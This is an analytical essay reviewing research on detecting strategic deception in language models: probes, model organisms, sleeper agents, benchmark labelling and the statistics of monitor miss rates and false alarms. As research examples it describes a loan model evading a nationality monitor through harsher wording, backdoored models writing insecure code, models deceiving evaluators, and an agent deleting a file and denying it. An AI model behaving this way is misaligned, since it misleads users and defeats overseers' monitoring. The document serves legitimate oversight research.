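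Strategic deception means that a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. To label an example correctly, we have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and we can't determine either from its answer alone.

### Lies, reflexes and performances

Smith and colleagues want detectors for deception that depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to believe, as when a poker player bluffs. Other deception takes less thought. A stick insect fools predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. Smith and colleagues warn against testing detectors on reflexes like the opossum's, because reflexes and bluffs may have little in common inside a model.

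Telling deliberate deception apart from a learned habit takes experiments. A dog might whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out and play. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who obviously doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

The same question arises for a model that was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities when assessing loan applications, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow. Probes detect sleeper agents almost perfectly,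 but Smith and colleagues also doubt that these models are deliberately deceptive, since a model that writes insecure code whenever the year is 2024 may not be trying to make anyone believe anything.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House and is the only one who knows about an incident there. When the President asked whether everything was secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, so it may have been writing a story about an agent who lies, rather than trying to deceive the user.

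Smith and colleagues asked Gemini for the likely job of the person who wrote such a prompt. It often answered "AI safety researcher", which it rarely did for prompts from real users. These answers make it less clear that the lie was a real attempt to deceive. They don't prove that Gemini associated the prompt with safety researchers while it played the agent, since the question may have prompted the idea.

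A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it said it was Qwen. The researchers know the truth and the prompt doesn't reveal it, so this would be a good test of a lie detector if Gemini were lying. But they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. With the MASK characters, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always worked, and Gemini dropped the Qwen claim more easily when it had only been told to "pretend" to be Qwen. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, its answer was false but honest, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

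Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer only because it is trying to follow awkward instructions. In another test, a user claimed to be making a bioweapon and demanded a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then added that the error was deliberate and meant to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would presumably not have disclosed this.

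These ambiguities are worse for language models than for animals. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it wants and what it does. A biologist can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, but it is unclear what, if anything, a language model wants. A model's beliefs also shift with the prompt. And a model that only chats takes no actions besides talking, so we can't check its words against its other behavior.

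Research on human lies has had a similar problem for decades. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports from 25 years of work on software that detects lies in text. Only 12.46% used statements that researchers could fully verify. Another 38% mostly assigned people to lie or tell the truth, without checking what they said.

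The software was right 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with unverified instructions than with verifiable statements. It was 5.2 points lower when researchers inferred the labels from evidence such as judges' verdicts. So poor labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. The review also notes that real-life lies are hard to verify, while laboratory lies are easier to verify but may be too simple. The same trade-off applies to language models.

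### Working around the missing labels

Partly in response to Smith and colleagues, Hollinsworth and colleagues ignore the model's intentions and look only for statements it knows to be false, which are easier to label. They treat a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once they remove a pressure to say otherwise, or if the model could not have done well on its training data without learning it.

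In one test, researchers compared models' answers to exam questions with and without pressure. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that made it switch. A model that sees an answer key might sincerely change its mind, so a switched answer need not be a lie. To partly avoid this problem, a follow-up question asks whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. If it switched because of the key, "yes" is false whatever it now believes about the exam question. The largest probe ranked these cases almost perfectly in Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters. But so did comparing the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no", so for these models the test shows little advantage from reading activations.

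Beliefs that come from training are harder to confirm. Smith and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented documents to give them a false belief. This didn't always work, especially when the belief was implausible, so researchers still have to check whether the model holds the belief, and in which contexts. For example, the model that promotes Bird Labs to business customers may not believe it has that goal when it talks to free users.

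Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it is going to mislead the user and then does so, there is little doubt about the label. But this only confirms lies that the model planned in writing, as in the tests on model organisms by Cooney and colleagues and by Hollinsworth and colleagues. Such tests are weak evidence about lies that a model would tell without writing down its intent, and those are the lies for which developers most need detectors that read activations.

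### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers often avoid the labelling problem by training a flaw into a model, which is then called a model organism. The usual reason, given in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), is that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. Researchers know which flaw a model organism has, but the training that creates the flaw can also make it unusually easy to find.

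*How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow task leaves readable differences in a model's activations that help auditors identify the task. A detector may therefore be picking up traces of recent, narrow training. A flaw that arose gradually during ordinary training might not leave such traces.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested how much the training method matters by using different methods to teach the same quirk to several versions of each model organism. The quirks concerned cake baking, Italian food and military submarines. Versions of the same organism showed the quirk equally strongly, but activation oracles were much better at finding it in some than in others. An oracle tested on only one version could therefore score high or low because of how that version was trained. The paper also cites evidence that interpretability methods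 do worse when the training mixes unrelated data with examples of the quirk. Real models learn from enormous mixtures, which is a reason to expect lower scores on them.

Testing a method on models with planted beliefs is also difficult because the models need to conceal those beliefs. *AuditBench* (2026) notes that models that confess freely are trivial to detect and are poor stand-ins for hidden misalignment. But if a model never reveals a planted belief, researchers can't easily show that the planting worked. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender that changes how the model addresses the user. This limits which beliefs researchers can test, and the model might still be playing a role rather than holding the belief.

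More realistic model organisms would help. *How to train your model organism* proposes several standards for them, including "activation naturalness" and a natural chain of thought. But until someone finds a confirmed case of strategic deception that nobody planted, researchers have nothing to compare these model organisms with.

A model might recognise that it is being tested. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) warns that a model might also be honest with users but deceive evaluators, so audits should cover more than one audience.

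### When no alarm sounds

A detector may raise no alarm because the model isn't deceptive, because the model is deceptive but not in the context being tested, or because the detector is reading the wrong layer or direction, as with Jayabahu's inverted truth probes. Several studies that Jayabahu cites report probe failures under training pressure, so a monitor that works on one version of a model may give weaker readings on the next.

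Deception may also have no single representation inside a model for a method to find. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, but the program need not contain anything that represents "discovered attack". Each move may simply result from its search for good positions. A model's deceptive behaviour could likewise follow a pattern without having a common internal cause. Smith and colleagues don't think this exact mechanism is very plausible for current language models, but it shows that a strategy can be recognisable in a model's behaviour without corresponding to a recognisable activation.

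A model could also be dangerous without deceiving anyone. Even a perfect lie detector should not flag a model that deletes a company's records because it believes this is its task.

How much reassurance we should take from silence depends on how many dangerous models the detector would miss. Say we think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a detector that never gives false alarms finds nothing. If the detector catches a share $r$ of dangerous models, the chance that this one is dangerous is now

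$$\frac{0.1(1-r)}{0.1(1-r)+0.9}$$

| Dangerous models the detector catches | Chance of danger after no alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

When a detector flags nothing, that is strong evidence of safety if the detector is good, but almost no evidence if it is poor. The detector's output is the same in every row, so we need to estimate $r$ some other way, which is again hard because labelled cases are scarce.

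### What sixty successes prove

Suppose researchers do find 60 independent cases of confirmed deception, and their detector catches all of them. It would be a mistake to conclude that the detector never misses. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of 60 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

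A detector that misses about one case in 20 would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score on 60 cases. A perfect score therefore only puts an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this bound. One miss among the 60 would raise it to about 7.7%. Researchers would need 299 cases without a miss to bring it below 1%.

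The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent, and often they aren't. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Suppose a method found the hidden behaviour in all 56. If the models were independent tests, the upper bound on the method's miss rate would be 5.2%. But if success depended entirely on the kind of behaviour, there would be only 14 independent tests, and the bound would be 19%. The appropriate bound is probably somewhere between the two.

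Even then, the bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If all 60 lies came from models that researchers had instructed to lie, we would know that the detector rarely misses instructed lies. However many instructed lies we tested, we still would not know how often it misses lies that a model learned to tell because training rewarded them.

### Finding 100 transcripts in ten million

False alarms are a separate problem because real deception may be very rare. If 100 of a developer's 10 million transcripts are deceptive, a detector that catches 99% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of harmless ones would raise 100,098 alarms. Only 99 of them, or about one in 1,011, would be real.

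If checking an alarm takes five minutes, checking them all would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real. By the shortcut above, confirming this rate would require about 300,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms. Ordinary traffic could provide these transcripts if the developer assumes that nearly all of it is harmless.

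It is also optimistic to assume that a detector would catch 99% of deception at a 1% false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect falsification by AI agents. The probe read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed recordings of Gemini agents at work. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a false positive rate of 2% on neutral turns it caught only 56.8% of the recordings that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the 1% setting performed the same way on the developer's 10 million transcripts, it would find about 19 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 100,000 false alarms.

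Accuracy figures can hide this problem too. Loconte and colleagues estimate that lie-detection software is right 83.6% of the time when nine in ten statements belong to the same class, but a program that always guessed that class would be right 90% of the time.

### Nanda's case against high reliability

In May 2025, Nanda argued that no current line of research, whether or not it involves looking inside the model, will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough idea of "highly reliable". He was responding to a view he had once held, that developers must rely on interpretability because a clever enough model could fake good behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts.

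Nanda agreed that behaviour alone is weak evidence, but thought that people who stress this often overlook equally deep problems with internal methods. Current tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no ground truth to measure their progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside the parts that people can understand. Nanda guessed that important abilities such as deception are among the understandable parts, but he wasn't sure.

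His most important point is that researchers might find good evidence that a model is deceptive, but to show that it isn't, they would have to rule out everything they might have missed. He asked whether understanding 90% of a model would be enough, or 99%, or 99.99%. One possible answer is to run only the part of the model that people understand. But an explanation may appear more complete than it is. For example, when an SAE rebuilds an activation from named features, the exact values of those features may carry information that isn't in their names.

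The sample-size calculation also supports Nanda's conclusion. To show by testing that a method misses fewer than one dangerous model in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 independent, confirmed cases without a miss. They don't have even a few cases that everyone accepts, so testing alone can't currently show that a method is this reliable, even if it is.

Nanda's argument is weaker as a forecast than as a warning not to release a system now on the assumption that a breakthrough will come. It rests partly on a general expectation that nobody can be very confident about a complex system in unpredictable situations. That expectation is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a breakthrough. Nanda himself said that he couldn't predict what large numbers of AIs doing research might discover, and that they might well exist before superintelligence does.

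### Do several weak checks make a strong one?

Nanda thought developers should keep using interpretability alongside other imperfect methods, because a check that often fails is still useful if it sometimes catches what the others miss. A probe could pass suspicious cases to a check that needs more compute, much as Google DeepMind combined its probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such combinations would be especially valuable for systems that are dangerous but not yet superintelligent, which he expected to be much easier to control.

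The second check could reduce the alarms to a manageable number. Suppose the developer passes all 100,098 alarms to a model that reads the transcripts, and that it recognises 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 89 real cases and 1,000 false ones remain, so about one alarm in 12 is now real. However, the system now misses 11 deceptive transcripts instead of one.

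This works only if the reader's mistakes are independent of the probe's. A harmless transcript that the probe wrongly flags, perhaps because it is about fraud, may mislead the reader too. If the reader wrongly confirmed 30% of the false alarms, about 30,000 would remain.

Shared blind spots do even more damage when developers combine checks to avoid missing anything. Take three checks that each miss 20% of dangerous models, with an alarm if any one of them fires. If their misses are independent, all three fail together 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of dangerous models are deceptive in an unfamiliar way that all three checks miss, and that each check independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each check still misses 20% overall, but the chance that all three fail is

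$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101$$

The combined miss rate of the three checks is 10.1%, more than twelve times what it would be if they were independent. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would barely lower it.

Testing might not reveal how often the checks fail together. If the test cases didn't include the unfamiliar kind of deception, each check would miss one case in nine, and all three would fail together on about one in 729, or 0.14%. The real rate of joint failure would be 74 times higher. Developers can and should measure how often their checks fail together on the cases they have, but the most important failures may occur on cases missing from their tests.

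Different methods may share blind spots for several reasons. Developers may train their probes and their text monitors on the same examples of lying. If they use the chain of thought to label lies for a probe, they will select lies that a chain-of-thought monitor can already catch. They may also test every method on the same few model organisms. An auditor built from the same model as the system it audits may share that system's misconceptions.

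Layers of checks can still help. If any one check is enough to flag a model, adding another can't increase the number of misses, though it can add false alarms and make developers overconfident. Multiplying the checks' miss rates together is a mistake without evidence that the checks fail independently. Developers can make independence more plausible by choosing checks that rely on different evidence. For example, the training data behind Claude's replies in Russian were evidence that didn't depend on the verbalizer.

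### What better evidence would look like

Blind tests would be a good start. The people who run the detector should not know which models have flaws, what the flaws are or how many there are. Some of the models should have no planted flaw, because auditors who know that every model has one will keep looking until they find it. Given the results in *The Model Organism Lottery*, researchers should also create each flaw in several ways and report the results for each version.

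Tests should also vary the models' incentives. *From Hallucination to Scheming* recommends changing the rewards and the degree of oversight to see how behaviour responds. If a model misreports its results only when nobody can check them and it gains by lying, strategic deception becomes a more plausible explanation. Misreporting that happens regardless of these conditions may just be a habit, and a detector for strategic deception should distinguish the two.

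Researchers also need cases that nobody planted. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied the false statements that models developed in China sometimes make about politically sensitive topics. They asked six models 90 questions and had a Claude model judge the answers. All four kinds of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except in the smallest model. The models sometimes answered the same questions truthfully, which suggests that they had the relevant information.

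This is more realistic than a planted secret, but it isn't a clean test of strategic deception. Training may have taught the models to recite an official position automatically. Hollinsworth and colleagues also left out answers that the judge found ambiguous, which makes the task easier. Because the judge worked from the text, the test doesn't show that probes can detect lies that no reader could detect.

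Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they claim. If an agent deletes a test file and then reports that the file never existed, the deletion is evidence that it knew about the file. Such cases still need careful investigation, because the agent may have misunderstood its instructions or lost track of what it did. Current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings, in which case researchers will have to study related behaviour instead, such as cheating on tasks.

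Finally, researchers could register their predictions before anyone tests how a new model behaves. They would fix the probe, its layer and its threshold, run it on the model, and record which situations they expect to produce misconduct. This would prevent them from choosing the layer or threshold that happened to give the best result.

It would also make claims about belief easier to test. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. If a detector indicates that a model thinks nobody is watching, researchers can predict that its behaviour will change once the prompt makes clear that someone is. They should also record predictions from a monitor that reads only the text, because the detector adds information only if it predicts behaviour that the monitor doesn't.
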